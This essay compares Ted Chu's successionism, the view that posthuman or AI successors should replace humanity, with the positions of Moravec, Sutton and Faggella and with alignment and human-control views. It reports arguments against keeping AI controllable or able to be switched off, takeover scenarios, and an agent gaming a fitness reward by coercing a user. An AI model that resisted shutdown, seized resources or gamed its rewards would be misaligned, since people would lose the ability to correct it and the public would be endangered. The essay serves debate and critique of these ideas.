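# Ted Chu's successionism compared with alignment-focused views of AI's future

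## What does Ted Chu say humanity is for?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI or other posthuman beings to succeed humanity as the main force shaping the future. A posthuman being descends from humanity or was made by it, but is no longer human in body or mind. Critics and reporters often apply the label "successionist" to people who do not use it themselves.

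Most work on AI safety aims instead for alignment, human control, or both. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals and values their makers intend, and human control means people can still direct, correct or shut down those systems. An AI could be aligned without being under human control, since people might trust it enough to let it act without them.

Ted Chu is an economist who argued in 2014 that humanity's purpose is to bring forth its successors. According to the Millennium Institute's staff profile, *Ted Chu*, he was chief economist of General Motors, then of two state investment funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. In September 2014 he became chief economist of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (Danaylov, 2014) describes a second career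 alongside these jobs, in which he did independent research on humanity's place in the universe, focused especially on AI, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology. In 2007 he founded the nonprofit CoBe Institute in Michigan. CoBe is short for Cosmic Being, Chu's name for the successors he hopes for, posthuman beings far more intelligent than people and free of human biology.

Chu's book, *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*, came out in March 2014. It is a work of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In *Book review*, the philosopher Zimmerman (2014) described the book's argument in detail and judged it perhaps the most important book for transhumanism since *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. 33rd Square's *A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* (2014) had quoted his praise for the book six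 months before the review, so his summary is best read as a sympathetic one.

### The argument

Reduced to premises and a conclusion, Chu's case runs like this:

1. Evolution is a creative process, and it has not ended with humanity.
2. Humanity is an end in itself and also a means to something higher.
3. Happiness and prosperity are good, but they are mainly means.
4. If people stay as they are, conscious life remains exposed to extinction.
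5. So people should deliberately create Cosmic Beings.

Chu uses "evolution" to mean the whole history of the cosmos, some 14 billion years in which matter gave rise to life and life to minds, and not only the change of species through natural selection. He argues that this process is still going on, so there is no reason to expect it to stop at humans, even though people tend to think of themselves as its summit. Humans now understand the process that produced them and can take part in it on purpose, which Chu calls conscious evolution.

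That could be true without implying anything about what people ought to do. A process can continue without improving, and biologists mostly use "evolution" for a process that has no goal. Chu needs a standard by which CoBe would be higher than humanity, not just later. He finds it partly in intelligence and creativity, and partly in philosophy and religion.

Chu's second premise is that humanity is an end in itself but "also a means to a greater end," in words that 33rd Square quotes. The first idea uses the language of Immanuel Kant, who held that one may treat a person as a means but never merely as a means. Taken seriously, it would forbid sacrificing human lives to make something better. Chu affirms this idea but gives much more attention to the second, and he wants people to embrace the greater end joyfully. In Zimmerman's summary, humankind is a temporary phenomenon, a stage on the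 way to something else. Neither Zimmerman nor 33rd Square explains how far the first idea would restrain the second if the two conflicted.

Chu's third premise is that prosperity and happiness are not what people are for, which is surprising from an economist, since economists usually take people's well-being as the thing to increase. He still thinks prosperity is good in itself, and that the freedom and initiative that produce it are the same qualities people will need in order to surpass themselves. A rich society also pays for the science. In a talk about the book, covered in 33rd Square's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014), he said the aim should be "not happiness of humankind" but to justify human existence by working out humanity's position and responsibilities in the universe. Foreword Reviews' *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* gives a gentler version, in which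 the future "includes but transcends" the search for happiness. A plan that made people miserable would fail in at least one respect under the gentler version, but might not under the one from the talk.

The fourth premise concerns extinction. A meteor could strike the Earth and end the self-conscious life that evolved here. If such life is rare in the universe, its loss would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, not only a human one. Standing still is therefore riskier than it appears. Chu adds, as Hans Moravec and Kurzweil had before him, that the beings people create might in time transform the whole cosmos, so he sees much to gain as well as to lose.

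This is a sound enough argument for doing something, but it is incomplete as an argument for successors, because human settlements on other planets or a programme for deflecting asteroids would address the same danger. Chu's answer to the idea of settlements is that people as they are now cannot travel far. According to the San Francisco Book Review's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), he holds that humans will have to change to venture into space. If that is right, it is a reason to add posthuman minds to the universe, so that a single disaster cannot destroy every mind, but not a reason for human minds to make way for them.

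### The economist's case for urgency

Chu also draws on economic history to explain why he thinks the work should start now. The futurist Alvin Toffler divided history into three waves: the agricultural, industrial and information technology revolutions. Chu says the real third wave is posthuman. He concludes from economic indicators that computers brought no break comparable to the first two and only prolonged the industrial revolution by a few decades.

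"Human beings are becoming a bottleneck of economic growth," Chu told Danaylov in a podcast interview in March 2014. Machines improve faster than people do. He compared current knowledge of how to produce better human beings to the hunter-gatherer stage, and complained that most economists ignore technology's power to change human nature. According to 33rd Square, he warned in the later talk that if people do not begin creating their successors, their role in the world economy will shrink anyway as more efficient devices and autonomous entities take over.

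Chu recommends making successors as a way to avoid obsolescence, yet a successor would seem to make its predecessor obsolete. The advice is coherent only if people can become the new beings themselves, or if they regard the new beings' achievements as in some sense their own. The argument also fits badly with his third premise. If prosperity is mainly a means, humans slowing growth is not in itself a reason to replace them, though it may well be a reason to expect that somebody will try.

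### Nietzsche and the need for a goal

Chu's argument for why anyone should want this future comes largely from Friedrich Nietzsche. Zimmerman suggests that the book could have been subtitled *Nietzsche 2.0*. Nietzsche wrote of the death of God, by which he meant that Europeans were losing the belief that had given their lives a purpose. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra offers them a new goal, the Overman, a being as far above humanity as humanity is above the ape. He says that without such a goal people will turn into the last man, who is satisfied with his comforts and has lost the ability to long for anything beyond himself.

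Chu thinks Nietzsche's "last man" has arrived, and he sees evidence of this in the modern habit of treating the satisfaction of preferences, which economists call utility, as the purpose of life. He wants CoBe to give people today something larger than themselves to aim at, as Nietzsche wanted the Overman to do for the Europe of his time.

Nietzsche also held that a goal is a perspective that people adopt to organise their lives. Chu devotes his longest chapter to perspectives, including how and why someone might adopt one that justifies the effort and risk of creating CoBe. He can therefore propose CoBe as a purpose worth choosing, on the ground that human life feels empty without one, and need not prove that the universe has a purpose and that CoBe is it. The gap between what evolution does and what people ought to do no longer defeats his argument, because people bridge it by choosing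 the purpose. But the argument has little force for anyone who does not find life empty, or who finds enough purpose in raising children or curing diseases.

Zimmerman, whose essay *Last Man or Overman* (2011) had already examined how transhumanists use Nietzsche's ideas, objects that Chu relies too heavily on the prologue of *Zarathustra*. In the prologue, Zarathustra describes humanity as something to overcome and as a walker on a tightrope over an abyss, but he changes his account of the Overman later in the book. Zimmerman does not press the objection very hard, because Chu mentions CoBe much more often than the Overman and seems to want inspiration from Nietzsche rather than a blueprint.

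Chu openly breaks with Nietzsche over the body. Nietzsche's Zarathustra tells his listeners to remain faithful to the Earth, and by extension to the living body, which the Overman would transform but not abandon. Chu wants to leave the body behind because, he says, it is fragile and is the source of the craving and aggression that cause so much suffering. He asks people to be faithful to cosmic creativity instead. This is a large departure, because Nietzsche saw the longing to escape the body as one of the sicknesses of the religion he was attacking. A reader who came to Chu through Nietzsche might suspect that Chu is reviving the religious idea of heaven with better technology.

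### God as a creative principle

Chu draws heavily on religious traditions that took shape in the period that the philosopher Karl Jaspers named the Axial Age (about 800 to 200 BC), particularly Taoism and the monotheism of the Bible. On Zimmerman's account, Chu takes God to be a creative force that is greater than the world and works through the evolution of the cosmos, whereas believers usually think of God as an eternal, unchanging creator. On this view, the Biblical teaching that God made people in his own image means that people resemble God by creating, and they honour God by making enormously intelligent beings who do not carry the burdens of human genes.

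This reinterpretation supplies the standard that premise 1 lacked, because being higher now means having more of the creative power that runs through the cosmos. It also widens Chu's audience. Many transhumanists are atheists and libertarians, but Chu also wants to reach believers and people of the left and the right, and he cites both Mao Zedong and Ronald Reagan. He especially hopes Chinese and Americans will talk to each other, since their countries may be crucial to creating CoBe. Some believers have taken an interest. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Human Purpose & Transhuman Potential* recommends the book for its picture of humanity as "the self-transcendent species." But Chu gives Christians who think of God as a person, with commands and affections, no reason to see creating CoBe as an act of worship.

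Chu suggests that the traditional Chinese recognition of human limits should always temper the urge to transcend.

### Three reservations

He is similarly careful about his own conclusion. He accepts that people may make CoBe their goal and still fail to create it, and that transhumanists may have misread cosmic evolution, in which case CoBe would not continue it. He also says nobody should call CoBe a destiny, because the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century used talk of destiny to justify terrible deeds.

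The possibility that Chu has misread the cosmos is the most damaging to his argument. If the cosmos has no tendency towards higher beings, premise 1 supports nothing and the "something higher" in premise 2 has no clear meaning. Meteors would still be a danger and people would still need a goal, but neither would be a reason to choose CoBe over other responses. Chu deserves credit for raising the possibility, but he does not treat it as a reason to wait. He argues that a rule of waiting until someone has settled the dangers would have blocked many valuable inventions of the past 150 years.

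Chu's warning about destiny is also hard to reconcile with some of his own sentences. He writes that he has "long sensed that the human era is coming to a close." One could fairly call this a forecast rather than a claim about destiny, but readers who are told that the posthuman era is upon us may still struggle to see it as one option among several.

### AI, and the people who remain

Chu names AI as just one of four technologies with which people could create their successors, along with robotics, nanotechnology and biotechnology. He has called CoBe "transhumans or cyborgs," and the Civilization Emerging page *Human Purpose And Transhuman Potential* describes humans as either becoming new forms of life or creating them. The San Francisco Book Review's reviewer found no detail in the book on how the change would happen and supposed that the likely method was selective breeding. Chu is also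 skeptical of the technological Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will set off a sudden, runaway acceleration of progress, because he finds it too simple. "When you look at evolutionary history, nothing is so smooth," he said in 2014.

In 2014 a reader could still dismiss the whole scheme on the ground that artificial intelligence was scarcely possible. Zimmerman expected this objection and thought people would have a much better idea of its merits in about 25 years, around 2039. By December 2026 the objection has lost most of its force, because AI systems now do a great deal of difficult intellectual work, some of it better than any person. Whether they could be Cosmic Beings is a further question. Chu's fourth premise is about the survival of self-conscious life, which he fears losing to a meteor, and very capable machines that felt nothing would not preserve it.

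He is much less clear about whether people would live on beside CoBe. In 33rd Square's paraphrase, the new species is to "succeed us," which suggests that humanity would end. If people could gradually become CoBe, the question would partly no longer apply to those who did. But Chu expects that a large majority will not adopt transhumanism, and he is in effect addressing the scientific, financial and intellectual elites who might. Billions of people would remain biological, and they may never have agreed to the project. Zimmerman reports that Chu acknowledges possible harms to them, perhaps including social changes more wrenching than those of the Industrial Revolution, but does not report what place Chu gives them once CoBe exists.

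He also reports no proposal for controlling CoBe, and neither does 33rd Square. Danaylov's list of topics for his 70-minute interview ranges from religion to bitcoin but doesn't include control or alignment. There is no known later statement by Chu about alignment research.

Chu's premises suggest that he would have little reason to want permanent human control over CoBe. If CoBe are worth creating because they go beyond human limits, permanent control would bind them to the judgement of the beings they are supposed to surpass. But he also admits that transhumanists may be mistaken about what cosmic evolution favours, which is a reason to keep temporary control, with the power to stop and correct the work until they know more.

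## How does Chu differ from Moravec, Sutton and Faggella?

At least three other people have argued at length for something close to Chu's conclusion. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached it in the 1980s by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks AI or augmented humans will take over regardless of what people prefer. Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, asks what kind of AI would deserve to take over. Like Chu, all three see humanity as a stage in a longer process, but they differ from him on what drives that process and how much say people have in it.

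### Moravec and the mind children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec describes intelligent machines as humanity's children, which would inherit human culture but not human genes. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) traces that inheritance back three billion years. Natural selection recorded successful changes in DNA, but slowly, because testing each change required a new body. Animals then evolved nervous systems that could learn within one lifetime, and language let people pass on what they had learned. Through culture, people now find in years techniques that biological evolution took millions of years to find. Moravec argues that once machines think as well as people, culture will be able to continue without biology, and humanity's "artificial progeny" will design smarter progeny of their own.

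Moravec bases his date for this on an estimate of the brain's computing power. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied by 10,000 and arrived at ten trillion instructions a second. Since computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, he expected a supercomputer to reach that figure by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Even if correct, the estimate does not show whether such machines are worth wanting, the question that occupies Chu.

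Moravec has described the fate of biological people in more than one way. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has no more than a hundred years left and offers advice on speeding up its end. Yet he did not want to be left behind himself. In *After Life*, he wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if he had to spend it "staring stupidly" at machines while they described their discoveries in baby talk. He thought better genes would not help enough, because protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and neurons switch too slowly. He looked instead for a way to move a human mind from its brain into a machine. Rasmus's *Mind Children*, a short notice of Moravec's book of the same name, reprints his assurance that people face "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" future.

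A few years later, he gave more thought to the people who stay biological. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) starts from unemployment. Robots would do nearly all the work but wouldn't buy anything, so money would accumulate in the industries they ran while human customers ran out of it. He proposes taxing the robot companies and paying out the proceeds as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race." Around the same time, he told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that he favoured redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes," and that international rules could protect countries too weak to tax the companies on their own.

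Voters would also keep the companies in check. Moravec would not give robots the vote, and he has few qualms about holding even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage," because engineers could build them to enjoy it. He wants to build the law into the machines, as an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. It might include all of corporate law along with human rights provisions. Police clauses would require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue company, and antitrust clauses would make overgrown companies split up. He was still proposing both kinds of clause in a 1995 *Wired* interview, part of which Elon University has archived.

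All this applies only on Earth. Anyone who wanted to become a machine, or to grow far beyond human limits, would have to give up legal standing as a human, along with the pension, the vote and the right to live on the planet. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space. They would be joined there by the former space divisions of failed robot companies. Moravec calls both groups "Exes." Ex-humans would have no mandatory laws from the start, and ex-companies would rewrite themselves until their old laws hardly mattered. Humans would therefore keep control of Earth for a time, while the Exes decided the future of everything else. An extract from Moravec's next book, which Blair printed after the interview, describes a growing region of thinking matter that absorbs whatever it meets, including whole alien biospheres, and preserves it as a simulation, with no exception for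 Earth.

Chu agrees with Moravec that minds can outgrow the biology that produced them and should spread through the cosmos. Moravec, a roboticist, also has a plan, including a tax policy, for the billions of people who decline to change. Chu, an economist, worked out a theology, but reviewers of his book report no comparable plan. He would probably dislike Moravec's plan, because a species living comfortably on a pension, with no work and nothing to aim at, closely resembles the last man, whom Chu took from Nietzsche as a warning. Moravec is untroubled by this and thinks humanity's tribal past prepared people well for "lives as idle rich."

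Moravec's Exes also cast doubt on one of Chu's hopes. Chu wants to leave the body behind partly because he blames it for craving and aggression. The Exes do not need biological bodies, yet they still compete for matter and energy, and natural selection still determines which of them last. Some clash over their interests, some live as parasites, and those that fall behind are likely to become raw material for their neighbours. Moravec does expect a good deal of decency among them, because beings with very long lives and enormous memories have reputations to protect. If he is right, shedding human biology would not be enough to make Cosmic Beings peaceful, because they would be peaceful only where it benefited them.

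### Sutton and the argument from inevitability

Where Moravec would keep superior machines in bondage, Sutton thinks this would be wrong and doubts that anyone could keep it up. He is best known as a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, asked him about succession, and Sutton replied with four claims:

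1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

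Sutton concludes from these that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI. The second possibility makes the conclusion milder than it first sounds, because the successors could be people or former people. He also allows that the outcome might be good or bad. He forecasts who will hold power, which does not imply human extinction.

Moravec's Earth is a possible exception to the claim that power goes to the most intelligent. Machines there pay taxes to much less intelligent humans because humans built them to want to. But the exception is weak, since Moravec himself expects the companies to study their customers' minds and steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers," and people who are that easily steered may not control very much by voting.

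The claim about divided humanity is true today, but Sutton also argues for keeping it true. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control," he said in a June 2025 lecture covered in the National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He fears that a central authority would abuse its power and stifle cooperation, which he called "the source of all that is good in the world." Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA that February, again urged people to avoid centralised control based on fear and to seek decentralised cooperation. Someone else might accept his forecast but decide that governments should build the missing authority while they still can, so the succession Sutton calls inevitable depends partly on people following his political advice.

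Besides calling succession inevitable, Sutton told Patel that people should think positively about it. He argued first that people have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, and that succeeding would be a triumph for science and the humanities. His second reason takes "the point of view of the universe." Dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities, which Sutton counts as one of the four great stages of the universe. He thinks this stage is new because designers can understand the intelligence they create. People already make intelligent beings by having children, but they do so by replication, without knowing how the intelligence works. A designer who does know can change it in other ways and at other speeds, and designed minds can go on to design more.

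Chu tells a very similar cosmic story, and he too wants people to take part in it knowingly. His case may depend on people regarding their successors' achievements as partly their own, which Sutton thinks they can do. Sutton says it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by, though he admits that people hold their views so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice.

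But Sutton's offspring would inherit much less from humans than Moravec's. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a talk at MIT where he set out his plan for an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world." It would learn from its own experience and set problems for itself, much as a baby does with toys. Large language models, which learn from what people have written, are closer to the heirs of human culture Moravec had in mind, but Sutton considers them a dead end. People may still value a successor that doesn't take after them, but anyone who welcomes successors because they will carry on human culture has less reason to welcome Sutton's.

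The comparison with children also shapes Sutton's view of control. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that, at a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He suggested that people might in some contexts regard them more as citizens than as tools, though he made an exception for self-driving vehicles. His model was human society, where people with different goals mostly live together without being perfectly aligned. In remarks to the *Wall Street Journal* quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began his answer, "I don't think there's anything sacred about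 human DNA."

This is hard to reconcile with the four claims, because citizens share power, while the claims lead to a world in which the most intelligent accumulate it. Sutton is aware of the problem, and the outline of his undated slides *Creating Human-level AI* lists "The hard problem: Sharing power." In Singapore, he proposed changing the world AIs live in so that they find cooperation natural. That might work while humans still have something to offer, but it is much less reassuring once they have little that an AI needs.

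When Patel pressed Sutton on which values to give AI, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people." A person could refuse to augment herself but still have to live in a world that more intelligent beings had come to dominate. If Sutton is right that no one can prevent such a world, its arrival cannot depend on her consent.

Chu differs from Sutton most over whether people can choose the outcome. Chu sees Cosmic Beings as a goal rather than a destiny, whereas Sutton, in the UCLA talk, described AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development. Sutton is more modest, however, about steering the future. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wants, because others want it to evolve differently and conflict follows. He recommends that people attend to their own goals and families. That advice conflicts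 with Chu's wish for a single purpose for the whole species.

### Faggella and the worthy successor

Faggella interviewed Sutton in August 2024 on his podcast *The Trajectory*, in the episode *Richard Sutton* (2024), subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place." It was the second episode in his Worthy Successor series, which had reached its 34th by September 2026. Not every guest supports succession by current AI. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, for example, described AI as a "deep fake of intelligence."

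Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" in 1993, before the series began. He wrote that, depending on one's point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. He used the phrase as a passing description, but Faggella has made it a standard. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes Faggella's written definition, which says that a worthy successor has more capability, more intelligence, a greater ability to survive and "(subsequently)" more moral value than all of humanity.

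Going by the word in brackets, Faggella seems to think moral value follows from the other traits, so that a mind able to do and survive more is worth more. Many people would deny this. An AI could out-think and outlast everyone while feeling nothing or caring only about something pointless. If Faggella replied that such an AI would lack moral value and so would not be worthy, he would need a test for moral value besides capability. His definition does not mention consciousness, though he and the journalist Robert Wright (2026) discussed whether AI sentience matters in *AI After Us*. The question is more pressing for Chu, because he wants successors partly to save self-conscious life from extinction.

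Faggella is clearer about where value does not lie. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a remark quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, that "the eternal locus of all moral value" will not be "opposable thumbs." He speaks of keeping "the torch of life" alight through a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies or perhaps escape into other dimensions. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively takes Faggella's term "potentia" to mean something like the spark of life, and reads him as saying that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to hold a similar view and now rejects it, so this is an opponent's paraphrase, though a fairly sympathetic one.

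Faggella's prediction sounds closer to Sutton's than to Chu's. He told Sutner that humanity would most likely "fade out" not long after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. "I don't think we'll have much control," he added, but people might at least try to secure "a nice way of bowing out." This weakens his standard for a worthy successor, which is useful mainly because it gives people a reason to refuse unworthy ones, since people with little control may be unable to refuse any successor.

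Faggella's comments on regulation don't show whether he wants more time, although his position might suggest that he does. He told Sutner only that there should be the right amount of regulation, which is compatible with either moving quickly or halting. Faggella's *The Trajectory* includes a separate series on governing AGI, in which Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued that AGI demands new global coordination. Hosting Raskin does not commit Faggella to slowing down or to any international agreement.

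Faggella has also taken the idea to people who might act on it. In 2025 he held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream* quotes Faggella as saying that the guests included founders of AI companies valued at between $100 million and $5 billion. He said he organised it because the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but do not talk about it. A second, invitation-only symposium followed that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. The remark suggests that fewer people hold the view than the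 guest lists might imply.

Of the three, Faggella is the closest to Chu. Both offer a goal for people to choose, want life to spread far beyond the Earth, and write largely for elites. But Chu's Cosmic Beings might be people who have changed themselves, while Faggella's worthy successor is an AI that takes humanity's place. Chu asks people to embrace the future joyfully, while Faggella hopes for a decent exit for humanity. Faggella also judges the successor's moral value to be greater than that of all humans together. Chu says that humanity is an end in itself, a principle that, if taken seriously, rules out choosing between humanity and a successor by comparing their total value. But Chu never makes clear how much the principle would forbid, so the two might still agree in practice.

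### The four compared

In the table, "silent" marks a point on which the thinker has no known answer.

| | Chu | Moravec | Sutton | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does value come from? | The creative power at work in cosmic evolution | Silent on any general theory; he prizes the growth of knowledge and culture | Cooperation; silent on any deeper standard | Capability and the ability to survive, from which moral value follows |
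| Is succession inevitable or chosen? | Chosen; people may fail, and nobody should call it destiny | Mostly a forecast, though individuals choose whether to become machines | Inevitable; people choose how to regard it | Likely once AGI exists; people can choose to aim for a worthy successor |
| What must successors be like? | Far more intelligent and creative than people, and free of human biology | No fixed requirement; he expects enormous variety | No moral requirement; he expects agents that learn from experience | More capable, intelligent, durable and morally valuable than all of humanity |
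| What becomes of humans? | Some may become Cosmic Beings; silent on the place of the rest | They retire on taxes from robot companies, or leave Earth and become Exes | Some augment themselves and he hopes all can coexist; silent on how the others keep their place | They fade out, on friendly terms if possible |
| What role does control have? | Silent | Strict on Earth, through built-in laws, taxes and votes; it lapses in space | He opposes centralised control and would not treat powerful AIs as slaves | He expects people to have little, and hopes they can influence how they bow out |

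## Where do successionists and alignment advocates disagree?

Arguments about AI successors often run two questions together:

1. Could posthuman minds deserve the future?
2. Would they turn out good if nobody worked deliberately on their values?

Several of the people who warn most strongly about AI think a machine's mind could matter as much as a human one, but expect that the machines companies are now racing to build will care about nothing worthwhile.

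### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

Google co-founder Larry Page once told Elon Musk that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He said many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist," someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the *New York Times* account of this exchange in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

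Page and Musk were answering different questions. Page accused Musk of denying that machines could deserve the future, while Musk was predicting that machines would kill everyone alive. Someone with no special attachment to the human species could make the same prediction and object to the killing.

Page expected the machines to turn out well because he expected the best to win. But a contest for resources favours whatever is best at getting resources, as when bindweed beats roses in an untended garden, and the winner may not be better in any other way.

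Chu, Moravec, Sutton and Faggella all agree with Page that posthuman minds could deserve the future. They agree much less on whether those minds would develop good values without deliberate work. Moravec's proposal for built-in laws shows that he thinks they would not, at least on Earth. Faggella's standard for a worthy successor is useful only if some successors would be unworthy, but he also ties moral value to capability. Sutton hopes that the right surroundings will produce good values, and Chu hopes that the loss of the body will, whereas alignment researchers would try to produce them by shaping an AI's goals.

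Discussing the dispute between Page and Musk, the writer Scott Alexander worries that successors might lack consciousness or other things people value, such as individuality, art and philosophy. If any sufficiently intelligent information processing produces consciousness, successors will be conscious whether or not anyone plans for it, but nobody knows whether that is true. Alexander's worry therefore applies even to people who, like Chu, would gladly give way to a better kind of mind.

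### Keeping AI a tool

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, puts human control first. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable humans. He thinks AI without this combination can be extremely powerful and still remain a tool. A system with all three could replace people altogether, and he wants governments to stop companies from building one.

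He proposes controlling computing power. Companies would have to measure and report how much computation they use, and governments would cap the amount that anyone could use to train or run a model. Since only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, regulators could enforce the caps through the supply chain and security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, paying for any harm their systems caused even if they had taken reasonable care. Nobody could develop the most dangerous systems without first guaranteeing that they would be safe and controllable.

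Aguirre does not assume that a superhuman AI would be cruel or worthless. "Perhaps it would treat us well, perhaps not," he writes, but the future would belong to it either way. He also thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. An AI that reliably did what its owners wanted could still give a few companies control of most of the economy, or lead one great power to attack another before falling too far behind.

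He does not rule out people later choosing to build "more sovereign" successors, once they have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely. He hopes these systems would resemble wise benefactors. But because the choice to build them would be irreversible, he wants humanity as a whole to make it, whereas Chu appeals to elites.

### Wanting successors, but not these ones

Yudkowsky and Soares are much closer to the successionists than their reputation suggests. They accept cosmopolitan value, the view that a mind's worth does not depend on its species or on what it is made of. They say they care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like their own. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they call a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans dystopian. Their argument against building it soon goes roughly like this:

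1. A good future, by cosmopolitan standards, would contain many different kinds of minds living well.
2. Most possible minds do not themselves care about such a future.
3. A superintelligence that did not care about it would use its head start to take the resources that other minds need.
4. So if people hand the future to the first superintelligence they manage to build, they will probably lose the variety that made successors attractive.

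They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, that a tolerant society may not survive if it gives power to the intolerant. In their view, someone who welcomes strange minds has a reason to keep absolute power away from a mind that would allow no others.

Soares illustrates the argument with a parable. An AI engineer is reassured by the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then burns every living thing on Earth for fuel, along with the young civilisations around other stars, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets never repeat themselves, so the result is complex, but nobody is there to watch. The parable is awkward for Chu, who judges higher beings by their creative power. The puppet shows never stop producing something new, and he would reject them only because he also wants someone to be conscious.

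The argument is weakest at the second and third steps. Developers do not pick at random from all possible minds, so the fact that most possible minds are indifferent is weak evidence about the minds that training produces. The third step is strongest if one system gets far ahead of all the others. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete, and rivals might prevent any one of them from taking everything. That would help humans only if some of the rivals cared about humans, or at least gained something from leaving them alone.

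### Do good values come free?

Patel argued for deliberate work directly to Sutton. He accepted Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable, but denied that people should be comfortable with it just because they regard AIs as their offspring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad." Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being offered.

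Patel then used Sutton's comparison with children to argue against him. He said parents should not plan for a son to become president, but they do try to give him good values so that he will behave decently if he ever has power. Patel suggested doing the same with AI by teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said this does not stop people from giving their children a good education. Sutton accepted that people try to teach children general principles, but added that children will still come up with values their parents find strange.

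Sutton doubts that people agree on which values to teach AI, and he expects the results to drift, but he did not reject the idea of teaching them. His doubt about agreement is reasonable for politics or religion, but much less so for murder, the case that worries his critics most. Earlier in the interview, he had warned that an AI which absorbed knowledge from outside could take in "hidden goals" and lose its own mind to them. If so, the people building an AI also have reason to fear that its values could go wrong without its noticing.

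In an older remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Sutton imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone, then asked, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent ..." This conflates human extinction with humans no longer being the most advanced minds, which could also happen through gradual, voluntary change in which nobody dies.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, also described how an AI might get its goals. Agents would learn mostly by acting in the world, and their rewards would come from things that instruments can measure. If a user wanted to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user could also report how satisfied she was, and the system would use her reports to adjust which measurements counted. Silver has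 argued that this feedback would lead an agent to change its behavior if it began to cause distress.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who specialises in this kind of learning, thinks the plan would fail in two ways. An agent may find a way to score well that nobody wanted. It could get excellent fitness readings by forcing the user to exercise endlessly, and excellent satisfaction reports by pressuring her or changing what she wants. Adjusting the mix of measurements does not help if the agent could score well on every available mix by doing something disastrous.

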